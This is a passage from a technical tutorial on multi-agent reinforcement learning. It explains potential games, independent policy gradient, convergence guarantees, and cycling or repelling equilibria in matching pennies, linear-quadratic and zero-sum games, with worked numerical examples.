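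A single-player learner needs a reward at every step, so $\Phi$ has to be the expected discounted sum of some function $g(x,a)$. A small program then wraps the simulator, takes all players' actions, and returns the new state and $g$ instead of the $N$ separate rewards. The learner treats the players' actions as one joint action. After training, each player keeps the part of the policy that produces its own action.

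*Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) proves that a Markov potential game with finitely many states and actions always has at least one deterministic equilibrium. DDPG's inability to represent random policies therefore matters less in these games. Rock-paper-scissors has no deterministic equilibrium, so it cannot be a potential game.

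A simulator alone can also show that a game has no potential. Player 1 changes its policy, then player 2 does, then player 1 changes back, then player 2 does. If a potential exists, it ends where it started, so the four gains, each measured for the player who moved, must sum to zero. In matching pennies, player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if two coins match and loses 1 otherwise. If the coins start matched and player 2 moves first, each of the four switches turns the mover's loss into a win, a gain of 2. The gains sum to 8, so the game has no potential. A few loops that sum to zero do not prove that a potential exists, but one sum clearly different from zero rules it out.

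### When the rewards split

Valcarcel Macua and colleagues give a condition on the rewards themselves. Each reward must have the form

$$r_k = g + \Theta_k$$

where $g$ is the same for all players and $\Theta_k$ is something that player $k$ cannot influence. Whatever player $k$ does, $\Theta_k$ then adds the same amount to its return, so the differences between its policies come entirely from $g$. If all players have the same reward, $g$ is that reward and $\Theta_k$ is zero.

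"Cannot influence" is a stricter requirement than it looks, because it includes influence through the state. Suppose two tenants heat a shared hall. Let $x$ be the distance of the temperature from its target and $u_k$ the heating that tenant $k$ supplies. Each tenant dislikes the wrong temperature and pays for its own heating, so

$$r_1 = -x^2 - u_1^2 = \left(-x^2 - u_1^2 - u_2^2\right) + u_2^2$$

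The bracket is common to both tenants, and $u_2^2$ is left over. If tenant 2 follows a timetable set in advance, tenant 1 cannot change $u_2^2$ and the game has a potential. If tenant 2 instead reacts to the temperature, tenant 1 can change $u_2^2$ by changing the temperature, so this split no longer gives a potential.

*On Linear Quadratic Potential Games* (Hosseinirad, Salizzoni and colleagues, 2023) studies two players who share a one-dimensional state with linear dynamics and have quadratic costs. It proves that if the players use feedback on the full state, the game has a potential only if their costs are identical at every step after the first. The paper also corrects earlier work that claimed games like the heated hall have a potential under feedback. Potential games are much more common when each player's action affects only its own part of the state and its policy depends only on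 that part. Examples include vehicles that keep a formation, each steering by its own position, and firms that sell from their own stocks.

The method finds an equilibrium only within the chosen family of policies, and it can miss others in that family because not every equilibrium maximises the potential. Suppose two manufacturers each choose plug A or plug B, and each earns 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. Both choosing B is an equilibrium, since a firm that switches alone earns nothing, but the potential is highest when both choose A. Maximising the potential perfectly would therefore never find the B equilibrium, even if a real market has settled into it.

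### The fish war

If each country takes a constant share of the stock, its reward is $\log(w_k x) = \log x + \log w_k$. Adding and subtracting the other countries' terms gives

$$g = \log x + \sum_j \log w_j, \qquad \Theta_k = -\sum_{j \neq k} \log w_j$$

and $\Theta_k$ contains only the other countries' shares, which are constants. Valcarcel Macua and colleagues get the same potential by calculus. The derivative of each reward is $1/x$ with respect to the stock and $1/w_k$ with respect to the country's own share, and the function with exactly these derivatives is $g$. This works because the cross-derivatives match: country 2's share has the same effect on country 1's marginal reward as the reverse, namely none.

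With two countries and a starting stock of 1, the discounted sum of $g$ is

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[\log w_1 + \log w_2 + \frac{\alpha\gamma}{1-\alpha\gamma}\log(1-w_1-w_2)\right]$$

Setting its derivatives to zero gives shares of 0.355, the Nash equilibrium. If a single learner maximizes the sum of the rewards instead, the optimum moves to the cooperative shares of 0.275. This happens because the sum contains $\log x$ twice, once for each country, which doubles the last term in the bracket. The potential contains $\log x$ only once, because a country considering a deviation weighs only its own loss from a smaller stock.

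| Shares | Potential $\Phi$ | Sum of the two returns |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation: 0.275, 0.275 | −32.35 | −38.89 |
| Country 1 deviates: 0.399, 0.275 | −31.27 | −40.43 |
| Equilibrium: 0.355, 0.355 | −30.84 | −40.96 |

From the first row to the second, the potential rises by 1.08, which equals country 1's gain from deviating, while the sum of the returns falls.

The potential depends on what the countries can condition their catches on. If they commit in advance to tonnages $c_k$, country 1 cannot influence country 2's catch, and $\sum_j \log c_j$ is a potential. This is the sum of the rewards, so maximizing it gives the cooperative outcome, which agrees with Amir and Nannerup's result for open-loop plans.

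A neural network can make a country's share depend on the stock. The term $-\log w_2(x)$ then changes with the stock, so country 1 can influence it, and $\Phi$ no longer matches country 1's incentives exactly. Maximising $g$ still gives 0.355 in this game, because the best policy for $g$ is a constant share and the best response to that policy is also a constant share. In a game where this doesn't hold, a network that takes the shared state as input could maximise $g$ without reaching an equilibrium.

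### Four transmitters and one learner

Valcarcel Macua and colleagues tested the method on four battery-powered transmitters that send data to the same receiver. At each step, transmitter $k$ chooses its power $a_k$. A higher power raises its own data rate, interferes with the others and drains its battery $x_k$. Its reward is

$$r_k = \log\left(1 + \frac{h_k a_k}{1 + \sum_{j \neq k} h_j a_j}\right) + c\,x_k$$

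where $h_k$ is the strength of its channel and $c$ is the value of remaining charge. The logarithm of the fraction is a difference of two logarithms, which gives the split

$$g = \log\Big(1 + \sum_j h_j a_j\Big) + c\sum_j x_j, \qquad \Theta_k = -\log\Big(1 + \sum_{j\neq k} h_j a_j\Big) - c\sum_{j\neq k} x_j$$

$\Theta_k$ contains only the other transmitters' powers and batteries. Transmitter $k$ cannot influence these if each of the others sets its power based only on its own battery.

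The channels had base strengths of 2.019, 1.002, 0.514 and 0.308, and at each step the simulator multiplied each by a random number between 0.5 and 1. A random factor between 0.7 and 1.3 set how fast each battery drained. TRPO trained a policy network with three hidden layers of 32 units. The network output the mean of a normal distribution over powers. Training ran for 400 iterations of 4,000 simulator steps (1.6 million in all), with a step-size setting of 0.01.

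The rewards were chosen to make the problem convex, so that a standard solver could supply benchmarks. The solver cannot handle random quantities, so the experiment used 100 sampled sequences of channel strengths and drain factors, each 100 steps long, in two ways.

| Method | What it knows | Value of the potential |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO | Only what the simulator returns | 32.34 |
| Solver, after averaging the 100 sequences into one | The equations and the average conditions | 33.19 |
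| Solver on each sequence separately, results averaged | The equations and every future random value | 34.90 |

TRPO reached 97.4% of the first benchmark and 92.7% of the second. The second benchmark is an upper bound because no real policy can foresee the randomness.

This comparison concerns the value of the potential. Valcarcel Macua and colleagues did not hold three transmitters' policies fixed and measure how much the fourth could gain by changing its own. The inequality for $d_k$ still implies that no transmitter can gain more than about $34.90 - 32.34 = 2.56$. The lower benchmark probably gives a valid bound too, of about 0.85, because the rewards are concave and replacing random conditions with their averages can then only help a policy that reacts to batteries alone. Whether 0.85 is small depends on the transmitters' individual returns, which the paper does not report. The bound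 also assumes that each transmitter reacts only to its own battery. The paper's formulas have this form, but its description of the network does not specify which battery levels the network takes as input.

### How much prior knowledge the method needs

TRPO trains on a black-box simulator with "no prior knowledge" of the rewards or the dynamics, as Valcarcel Macua and colleagues say. But its reward was $g$, while a simulator of the game returns $r_1$ to $r_4$. Deriving $g$ from these four rewards requires knowing their form.

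In the transmitter game, they need not know everything. From the formula for $r_k$, the quantity $1 - e^{-(r_k - c x_k)}$ is transmitter $k$'s share of the total signal (including background noise) at the receiver. Adding up these shares gives

$$\log\Big(1 + \sum_j h_j a_j\Big) = -\log\Big(1 - \sum_k \big(1 - e^{-(r_k - c x_k)}\big)\Big)$$

so one can compute $g$ from the observed rewards and batteries without knowing the channel strengths or how fast the batteries drain. One does have to know that the reward is a logarithm of this kind, and the value of $c$. In the fish war, the equivalent formula is $g = r_1 + r_2 - \log x$. At a stock of 0.45 with a reward of −2.09 for each country, $g$ is −3.38. Someone who sees only those three numbers has no reason to subtract the logarithm of the stock.

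The single-learner method therefore suits problems with unknown dynamics and designer-written rewards, which are common in engineering, but not games whose rewards come from a program that cannot be inspected. Garrido-Merchán notes more generally that a reduction valid for planning need not be usable for learning.

Mguni, Wu and colleagues try to close this gap in *Learning in Nonzero-Sum Stochastic Games with Potentials* (2021). Their algorithm, SPot-AC, learns the equivalent single-player problem by interacting with an unknown game, and they show that small errors in the estimated potential cause only small errors in the result. They require the rewards to have a potential in each state, and a change of state to alter every player's reward by the same amount as it alters the potential. They criticise the 2018 conditions for requiring players to react to separate parts of the state, but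 the fish war with constant shares meets those conditions with a shared stock.

Their conditions seem too weak for players who react to the state. The fish war with catches measured in tonnes appears to satisfy both, with the sum of the rewards as the potential. Solving the single-player problem then leads to cooperation, but either country can gain 1.08 by deviating.

### Letting each player follow its own gradient

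There is a way to use a potential without knowing it. In a potential game, the difference between $J_k$ and $\Phi$ does not depend on player $k$'s policy, so

$$\nabla_{\pi_k} J_k = \nabla_{\pi_k} \Phi$$

If all players simultaneously take a gradient step on their own returns, the joint step is a gradient step on the potential $\Phi$. This method, independent policy gradient, works when the rewards are entirely unknown, because the players don't need a formula for $\Phi$ or access to one another's rewards.

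In the fish war, both countries start at the cooperative share of 0.275, and each repeatedly adds 0.002 times the gradient of its own return to its share. The shares rise to 0.311, 0.332 and 0.344, and reach 0.354 after six updates. Both returns fall from −19.44 towards −20.48, while the potential rises at every step.

The step size matters more than for a single learner. Near the equilibrium, a step size of 0.01 is stable if one country learns while the other keeps its share fixed. If both learn at this rate, each corrects for a problem the other is already correcting, and they overshoot by more with every update.

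Leonardos and colleagues proved that the method works for finite games in which each player stores a probability for every action in every state. With exact gradients and a step size of $(1-\gamma)^3 / (2n\gamma A)$, where $n$ is the number of players and $A$ the largest number of actions, some policy along the way is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium after at most

$$T = \frac{16\, n \gamma D^2 S A\, \Phi_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^5 \varepsilon^2}$$

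iterations. Here $S$ is the number of states, $\Phi_{\max}$ bounds the potential, and $D$ measures how much more often some policy visits a state than the starting distribution does. The proof has two parts. Gradient ascent on a smooth function must reach a point where the slope is nearly zero. At such a point no player can gain much, because once the others' policies are fixed, a player with a flat slope is already close to its best response.

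The theorem's constants are very large. Leonardos and colleagues tested the method on a game with eight players, four places to go, two states and $\gamma = 0.99$. Players earn more in crowded places, but if more than four choose the same one, the game moves to a "distancing" state with much lower rewards until they spread out evenly. The theorem requires a step size of about $10^{-8}$ and, even with $D$ and $\Phi_{\max}$ set to 1, its upper bound on the iterations needed to reach $\varepsilon = 1$ is about ten trillion. With a step size of $10^{-4}$, all ten runs reached the same equilibrium. In the normal state the players divided equally between the two best places, and in the distancing state two went to each place. At a step size of $10^{-3}$, the method no longer converged consistently.

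### Convergence rates

Later work has improved the rates and weakened the information that players need.

| Work | What the players learn from | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Leonardos and colleagues | Exact gradients | $1/\varepsilon^2$ iterations |
| Leonardos and colleagues | Sampled play | $1/\varepsilon^6$ iterations |
| Ding and colleagues | Sampled play, values linear in given features | $1/\varepsilon^5$ samples |
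| Sun and colleagues | Exact values, natural gradient | $1/\varepsilon$ iterations |
| Etesami | Own costs, policies frozen while sampling | Average gap shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$ |
| Etesami | One cost per step, no resets | Average gap shrinks as $T^{-2/15}$ |

Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, removed the explicit dependence on the number of states and allowed infinitely many states, as long as each player's action values are linear in known features. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games*, obtained a rate of $1/\varepsilon$, which matches the single-player rate, but they needed exact values and a clear gap between the best action and the next best.

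*High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) treats a much harder setting, in which each player sees only its own cost, once per step, in a single run that never restarts. Under the resulting bound, halving the average deviation gap can take about 180 times as many steps, compared with 16 times when policies stay fixed during sampling. The paper's bounds also drop the coefficient $D$, which can grow with the number of states.

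Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Convex Markov Games and Beyond*, extend the potential case to players whose goals, such as exploring widely or imitating an expert, are not sums of rewards. Their method needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ samples if it can query a simulator at will, and $1/\varepsilon^5$ if it has to learn from ordinary play.

These theorems don't fully cover a typical training run. Many of the guarantees apply to the best policies seen during training or to an average over all of them, so the final policies may be worse. The theorems also assume tables of probabilities or linear features, not the deep networks that people train with PPO. The closest result for TRPO is for the natural policy gradient, which adjusts for curvature in the same way. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) proves that this method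 converges under mild conditions but leaves open whether TRPO does.

### Games that almost have a potential

A game can have a potential in each state taken separately without being a potential game as a whole. Leonardos and colleagues construct a game with two states in which player A earns 2 per step in one state and player B earns 2 per step in the other, whatever they do. Because the rewards do not depend on the actions, each state on its own is trivially a potential game. But the actions decide the next state, and either player can reverse the effect of the other's choice. The players are in effect playing matching pennies over which state comes next, so the whole game has no potential. If the actions did not affect the next state, a potential in every state would be enough, but Mguni and colleagues object that such a game involves no planning.

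Exact potentials are rare, so recent work allows approximate ones. *An α-Potential Game Approach to N-Player Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (2026) defines an α-potential game as one where, whenever a single player changes policy, that player's gain differs from the change in $\Phi$ by at most α (not the growth exponent in the fish war). Any joint policy whose $\Phi$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum is then an $(\alpha + \varepsilon)$-equilibrium.

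The hard part is finding a useful $\Phi$ and a small α. *Markov Population Potential Game* (2026), a paper on traffic, notes that every Markov game with finitely many states and actions is an α-potential game for some α, but that α can be arbitrarily large. In matching pennies, α cannot be below 2, which is the whole range of the payoffs. The guarantee is then only that no player can gain more than 2, which is true of any pair of policies.

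For some classes of games, researchers can do better:

- *Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games* (2026) calculates a bound on α from the matrices that describe how the players affect one another's costs.
- Etesami shows that congestion games in which each resource changes independently, such as machines with their own queues, have an approximate potential.
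- *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead looks for conditions under which a driving game has an exact potential.
- *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) covers players who see only part of the state. As Etesami summarises this line of work, each player acts on a short window of its recent observations, which turns the game into one that nearly has a potential.

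We cannot calculate α from a black-box simulator, but the four-step loop from the matching pennies example gives a lower bound on it. If the four gains sum to $s$, at least one differs from the corresponding change in $\Phi$ by $|s|/4$ or more, so α is at least $|s|/4$. If $|s|/4$ is larger than the deviation gain one is willing to accept, no choice of $\Phi$ will give a useful guarantee.

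## Training every player at once

Most games have no potential that anyone can write down, and the usual practice is to use independent policy gradient on them anyway, with every player updating at once:

$$\theta_k \leftarrow \theta_k + \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_k} J_k(\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N) \quad \text{for every player } k$$

Here $\theta_k$ denotes the parameters of player $k$'s policy and $\eta$ is the step size. Using PPO for each player's update gives independent PPO. This is efficient because all the players learn from the same batch of play. It reaches the equilibrium in the fish war with constant shares because that game has a potential. In a game without one, the players can circle the equilibrium or drift away from it, even with exact gradients and very small steps.

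### Going in circles

Matching pennies illustrates the problem. Let player 1 choose heads with probability $(1+x)/2$ and player 2 with probability $(1+y)/2$, so that $x = 1$ means always heads and $x = -1$ always tails. Player 1 wins when the coins match and has expected payoff $xy$. Player 1 maximises $xy$ over $x$, and player 2 minimises it over $y$. The only equilibrium is $x = y = 0$, where both players toss fair coins.

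The gradient of $xy$ with respect to $x$ is $y$, and with respect to $y$ it is $x$. One simultaneous update is therefore

$$x' = x + \eta y, \qquad y' = y - \eta x$$

Squaring and adding, the cross terms cancel:

$$x'^2 + y'^2 = (1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2)$$

Each update multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$, wherever the players start. At $\eta = 0.1$ the distance grows by 0.5% per update, or by a factor of 1.64 over 100 updates. The players circle the equilibrium once every 63 updates. When player 2 favours heads, player 1 moves towards heads. Player 2 responds by moving towards tails, and player 1 follows.

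The table shows a run that starts with player 1 choosing heads 75% of the time and player 2 tossing a fair coin ($x = 0.5$, $y = 0$). Exploitability in this game is $(|x|+|y|)/2$, so it starts at 0.25.

| Training | Final distance from equilibrium | Exploitability of the final policies | Exploitability of the averaged policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous, 100 updates at $\eta = 0.1$ | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
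| Simultaneous, 1,000 updates at $\eta = 0.01$ | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| In turn, 100 updates each at $\eta = 0.1$ | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.06 |

Smaller steps slow the outward drift but do not stop the circling. If player 2 updates after player 1, using the new $x$, the distance stays bounded but does not shrink.

The players' average strategies get much closer to equilibrium. As long as the players stay clear of the ends of the range, summing the first update rule over $T$ updates shows that the average of $y$ is $(x_T - x_0)/(\eta T)$, which goes to zero as $T$ grows. In matching pennies, averaging therefore gives an approximate equilibrium even if the two players never settle. This does not work in some other games, as the linear-quadratic case below shows.

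### When an equilibrium repels the learners

It helps to have a general test for whether learners that start near an equilibrium will reach it. Suppose each player minimises a cost, and let $\omega(\theta)$ be the list of all the players' gradients, each taken with respect to that player's own parameters. The joint update is $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\omega(\theta)$. Close to an equilibrium $\theta^*$, this is approximately

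$$\theta - \theta^* \;\leftarrow\; (I - \eta D\omega)(\theta - \theta^*)$$

where the matrix $D\omega$, the Jacobian, records how each gradient changes with each parameter. Every eigenvalue $\lambda$ of this matrix belongs to a direction in which the update multiplies the error by $1 - \eta\lambda$. If the real part of $\lambda$ is positive, the error shrinks once the steps are small enough. If it is negative, the error grows at every step size. In matching pennies the eigenvalues are $\pm i$, with real part zero, and $|1 \pm i\eta|$ is the factor $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$ again.

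The Jacobian of the players' gradients can have a negative eigenvalue at a Nash equilibrium. Suppose player 1 minimises $x^2/2 + 2xy$ over $x$ and player 2 minimises $y^2/2 + 2xy$ over $y$. If one player chooses 0, the other's best choice is also 0, so $(0,0)$ is an equilibrium. The Jacobian has 1 on the diagonal and 2 elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are 3 and −1. If the players start at $x = 0.1$ and $y = -0.1$, player 1's gradient is $0.1 - 0.2 = -0.1$, so it raises $x$, and by symmetry player 2 lowers $y$. Both players therefore move further from the equilibrium, even though neither could gain by being the only one to deviate from it.

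An equilibrium with eigenvalues of both signs is a saddle of the joint learning dynamics. (The literature on zero-sum games uses "saddle point" differently, to mean the equilibrium itself.) In this example, leaving the saddle does little harm, because if $x$ and $y$ must lie between −1 and 1, the learners end up at $(1,-1)$ or $(-1,1)$, which are both equilibria. Leaving is more serious in a game with no other equilibrium.

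### Linear-quadratic games

Such cases turn up in linear-quadratic games, which are about the simplest dynamic games with continuous states and actions. The next state is a linear function of the current state and the actions, and the costs are quadratic. The heated hall from the previous section is an example if the temperature responds linearly to heating. With a state vector $z$ and actions $u_k$,

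$$z_{t+1} = A z_t + \sum_k B_k u_{k,t}, \qquad f_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} z_t^\top Q_k z_t + u_{k,t}^\top R_k u_{k,t}\right]$$

Player $k$ minimises $f_k$ with a linear policy $u_k = -K_k z$, so the learning problem is to find the matrices $K_k$. The costs are undiscounted and are finite only if the policies together drive the state to zero.

With a single player, policy gradient converges to the optimal policy. *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues, 2019) studies several players following their exact gradients at once.

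They first prove that, if the initial state varies in every direction, a set of stabilising policies is a Nash equilibrium if and only if every player's gradient is zero. When all the gradients are zero and every policy except player $k$'s is held fixed, player $k$ faces a single-player linear-quadratic problem, where any policy with zero gradient is optimal. So $K_k$ is a best response, and the same holds for every other player. If training converges in a linear-quadratic game, it therefore converges to an equilibrium. In general games, simultaneous learners can also stop at points that are not equilibria.

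Their other theorem concerns whether training converges. If the equilibrium is a saddle of the joint dynamics, it has a neighbourhood in which the starting points that lead to it form a set of measure zero, so players who start at random points nearby almost surely do not converge to it. The proof relies on the joint update being a smooth, invertible map when the steps are small. Near the saddle, the points that flow into it lie on a lower-dimensional surface, just as a ball rolls to the exact centre of a horse's saddle only if it starts on the ridge line. Running the update backwards from that surface gives more lower-dimensional surfaces, which together still have zero volume.

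To see how often this happens, Mazumdar and colleagues generated games with two players and a two-dimensional state, varying three numbers, $b$, $q$ and $r$, and keeping most of the game fixed. Player 1's action moves both components of the state by the same amount, while player 2's action moves the second component by that amount and the first by $b$ times as much. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the state components and $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the players' actions, player 1's loss is $0.01x_1^2 + x_2^2 + 0.01u_1^2$ and player 2's is $x_1^2 + qx_2^2 + ru_2^2$. For each setting, they drew 1,000 matrices $A$ with entries between 0 and 1, computed an equilibrium of each game with a classical equation-based method, and checked the eigenvalues there. Depending on the setting, the equilibrium was a saddle in 0% to 25% of the games, with the peak at about $r = 0.35$ when $b = 0$ and $q = 0.01$.

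They found no such games with $b$ between −0.5 and 0.5, $q = 0.01$ and $r = 0.1$. This seems to conflict with their statement that at $b = 0$ at least 5% of the games were of this kind for every $q$ and $r$ they tried, so the exact frequencies may be unreliable. The 25% is also specific to this family of games, whose design puts the players in conflict. With a small $q$, player 1 cares mostly about the second component of the state and player 2 mostly about the first. At $b = 0$, player 2's action directly affects only the second component.

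One of the games has $b = 0$, $q = 0.147$, $r = 0.01$ and

$$A = \begin{bmatrix}0.588 & 0.028\\ 0.570 & 0.056\end{bmatrix}$$

The second component barely feeds into the first, so player 2 influences what it cares about mainly by disturbing the second component, which makes player 1 react. The eigenvalues at the equilibrium are 10.88, 2.02, −0.21 and −0.06. Mazumdar and colleagues started both players within 0.25 of their equilibrium policies and used a step size of 0.05. The policies moved away from the equilibrium and settled into a limit cycle, a closed loop that they repeated indefinitely. Different starting points led to the same loop.

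Neither the time averages of the players' parameters nor their average payoffs converged to their equilibrium values. Mazumdar and colleagues suggest that this may be because the equilibrium in this game repels the players, whereas the one in matching pennies neither attracts nor repels them.

The eigenvalues also show why a run like this can mislead. At a step size of 0.05, each update shrinks the error by 54% and 10% in two directions and increases it by 1% and 0.3% in the other two. Training would therefore seem to converge within a few dozen updates, but the remaining error would then double about every 66 updates in its fastest-growing direction until the players reach the loop.

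Halving the step size can help show why returns oscillate. If the steps were too large, as they were in the fish war at a step size of 0.01, the oscillation shrinks or disappears. If it is a cycle of this kind, it stays about the same size and takes twice as many updates to complete.

The theorem assumes exact gradients, but Mazumdar and colleagues argue that noisy gradient estimates and actor-critic methods have the same problem, because on average they follow the same path. PPO and TRPO do not follow the plain gradient, so the theorem does not cover them directly. Both limit the size of each update, but this does not prevent cycles that persist at arbitrarily small steps.

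### Why zero-sum games are easier

The positive results for simultaneous learning all hold only for restricted classes of games, and the most useful restriction is that the players' interests are exactly opposed. *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) studies linear-quadratic games in which player 1 minimises and player 2 maximises the same cost. The cost at each step is $z^\top Q z + u^\top R_1 u - v^\top R_2 v$, where $z$ is the state and $u$ and $v$ are the actions of players 1 and 2. The central assumption is that $R_2 - C^\top P^* C$ is positive definite, where $C$ is the matrix through which $v$ enters the dynamics and $z^\top P^* z$ is the equilibrium cost from state $z$. This means that as player 2's action grows, the penalty on it must grow faster than the gain from its effect on the state.

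This assumption makes the equilibrium attract learners that start close to it. Write the Jacobian in blocks, with each player's own curvature on the diagonal:

$$D\omega = \begin{bmatrix} H_1 & M \\ -M^\top & H_2 \end{bmatrix}$$

Since the players share one cost with opposite signs, their effects on each other are $M$ and $-M^\top$, which cancel in the real part of each eigenvalue. This leaves only $H_1$ and $H_2$, which are positive definite under the assumption, so every eigenvalue has a positive real part. Matching pennies is the borderline case in which $H_1$ and $H_2$ are zero. In a zero-sum game, the interaction between the players only rotates their strategies around the equilibrium, and any cost on their own actions damps the motion. In a general-sum game, the interaction can also push the strategies away from the equilibrium, and the damping may be too weak to prevent this.

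For starting points further away, Zhang and colleagues prove convergence only for a nested scheme, which trains player 1 to a best response before each gradient step for player 2. The proof also keeps player 2's policy within a safe set, and needs a further assumption to ensure that this set contains the equilibrium. They also simulated fully simultaneous updates, without the safe set, in a game that had a three-dimensional state and slightly violated this assumption. These updates converged too, although the cost did not move steadily towards its equilibrium value.

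**Learning at two speeds.** The nested scheme is an extreme case of letting one player learn much faster than the other. *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021) proves that in two-player zero-sum stochastic games, independent policy gradient converges to an equilibrium if the players' learning rates follow a two-speed rule of this kind. Each player needs to see only the state and its own actions and rewards. The paper also states that the rule is necessary.

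Matching pennies shows how two speeds help, and whom. Let player 1 use a step size of $\eta_1 = 0.001$ and player 2 one of $\eta_2 = 0.1$, with both $x$ and $y$ confined to the range from −1 to 1. Player 2 moves quickly to the end of the range that hurts player 1 most, so player 1 in effect improves its worst case. Starting from $x = 0.5$, it takes about 500 updates for $x$ to come down to zero. After that, $x^2/\eta_1 + y^2/\eta_2$ stays nearly constant, which gives

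$$|x| \le \sqrt{\eta_1/\eta_2} = 0.1$$

while $y$ keeps swinging between −1 and 1. An opponent can now win at most about 0.1 per game from the slow player, but up to 1 from the fast one. It therefore makes sense to keep only the slow player's policy, and to repeat the run with the speeds exchanged to get the other.

*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) guarantees last-iterate convergence, meaning the guarantee covers the policies the players are using at any given moment rather than an average. Both players learn at the same pace from one continuous run of play, without knowing the rewards or transitions or seeing each other's actions.

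The algorithm treats each state as a small matrix game whose payoffs combine the immediate reward with an estimate of future value. Each player's update includes a penalty that rises steeply as the probability of any action approaches zero, which supplies the damping that matching pennies lacks. The small games change whenever the value estimates do, so the algorithm holds these estimates fixed until the players have visited every state at least once, then moves them by a small, capped amount. It relaxes the penalty more slowly while the estimates are still poor. After $t$ steps, the sum of the two deviation gains is at most of order $t^{-1/4}$, so halving this bound takes about 16 times as many steps, compared with more than 500 times as many under the best earlier result for the same setting.

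The key assumption is that the expected time to get from any state to any other stays below some finite bound, whatever fixed policies the players use. Chess with automatic restarts violates this, because either player can avoid most positions forever. So does any game in which a resource can collapse and never recover. Like the theorems for potential games, this theorem does not extend to neural networks.

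### More than two players

The zero-sum structure extends to some games with many players. Ma (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games*, considers players on a network, where each player's reward is a sum of terms that each involve one neighbour, and all the players' rewards sum to zero. As in matching pennies, the players' effects on one another cancel when added up, so a small bonus for randomness is enough to make all their policies converge to a single point. Ma proves that the final policies form an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium after a number of iterations roughly proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. In tests on ten random games with three players, two states and five time steps, the method was as accurate as an established one that solves a separate game for every state and time step.

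It doesn't work with a black-box simulator, though, because the players must know the rewards and the transition rule and reveal their policies to one another after every iteration. The result also applies only to games of fixed length. For games that continue indefinitely, finding an approximate equilibrium in policies that depend only on the state is computationally intractable in general, even in this class.

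Randomness in the dynamics can help training converge when the players' interests are only partly opposed. *Policy Gradient Methods Find the Nash Equilibrium...* (Hambly, Xu and Yang, 2023) proves that natural policy gradient, which TRPO approximates, converges to the equilibrium in linear-quadratic games of fixed length with any number of players, provided that random shocks to the state are large enough. How large they must be depends on the game's parameters. In the paper's experiments, adding noise led to convergence even in cases where the method may fail without it.

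Someone with only a simulator cannot calculate this threshold, but they may be able to add noise to the simulated state. Zero-mean noise leaves the equilibrium policies unchanged in a linear-quadratic game but changes the equilibrium in other games. It makes the gradient estimates noisier in all games.

Without noise, there are few convergence guarantees. *A Policy Iteration Algorithm for N-player General-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2024) says that natural policy gradient may then fail unless the initial policies and step sizes are chosen carefully. It also says that the general convergence properties of these methods are not fully understood. One way to make progress is to restrict what the players can react to. *Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games* analyses simultaneous gradient steps for players who each respond only to their own part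 of the state, a restriction that also makes those games close to potential games.

### Steering the players with a guide

A more recent remedy adds damping on purpose. In *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Search for Non-Cooperative Dynamic Games*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2025) give each player a guiding policy and penalize deviations from it with a weight $\rho$. For linear-quadratic games, they prove that with any guide that keeps the system stable and a large enough $\rho$, every eigenvalue has a positive real part, and learners that start near the equilibrium of the modified game converge to it. In a two-player example where plain policy gradient cycles, a weight of 0.001 stopped the cycle, even with a deliberately wrong guide.

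However, the players converge to the equilibrium of a different game. According to Li and colleagues, the resulting policy is roughly a weighted average of the guide and the true equilibrium policy, with weight $\rho/(1+\rho)$ on the guide, plus an error that depends on the dynamics. They therefore recommend the smallest $\rho$ that stabilises training.

That advice can go wrong when the extra error is large. Take the earlier game with costs $x^2/2 + 2xy$ and $y^2/2 + 2xy$, and add penalties of $\rho/2$ times each player's squared distance from a guide at $(0.1, -0.1)$, slightly off the equilibrium at zero. The eigenvalue −1 becomes $\rho - 1$, so training is stable for $\rho > 1$. Each player then settles at a distance of $0.1\rho/(\rho-1)$ from zero, which is 0.3 at $\rho = 1.5$ and 0.125 at $\rho = 5$. Just above the threshold, the outward push almost cancels the pull of the guide, so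 a small error in the guide causes a large error in the result. It is safer to try several weights and compare the deviation gains in the original game.

For nonlinear games, Li and colleagues construct the guide during training. From a sampled state, they simulate the current policies for 10 or 20 steps, approximate the game along that path as linear-quadratic, solve the approximate game for its equilibrium, and use the first action as the guide. They tested the method on three cars merging into one lane and on a six-player basketball formation with a 24-dimensional state. It reached high rewards faster and with less variation between runs than independent PPO, MADDPG and two other baselines.

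Training became faster and more stable in these tests, but the results give little evidence of whether the learned policies form an equilibrium. Li and colleagues judged the policies by total reward and by inspecting the simulated paths, because exact equilibria are hard to compute in these games. A high total reward can even be evidence against an equilibrium, as with cooperation in the fish war.

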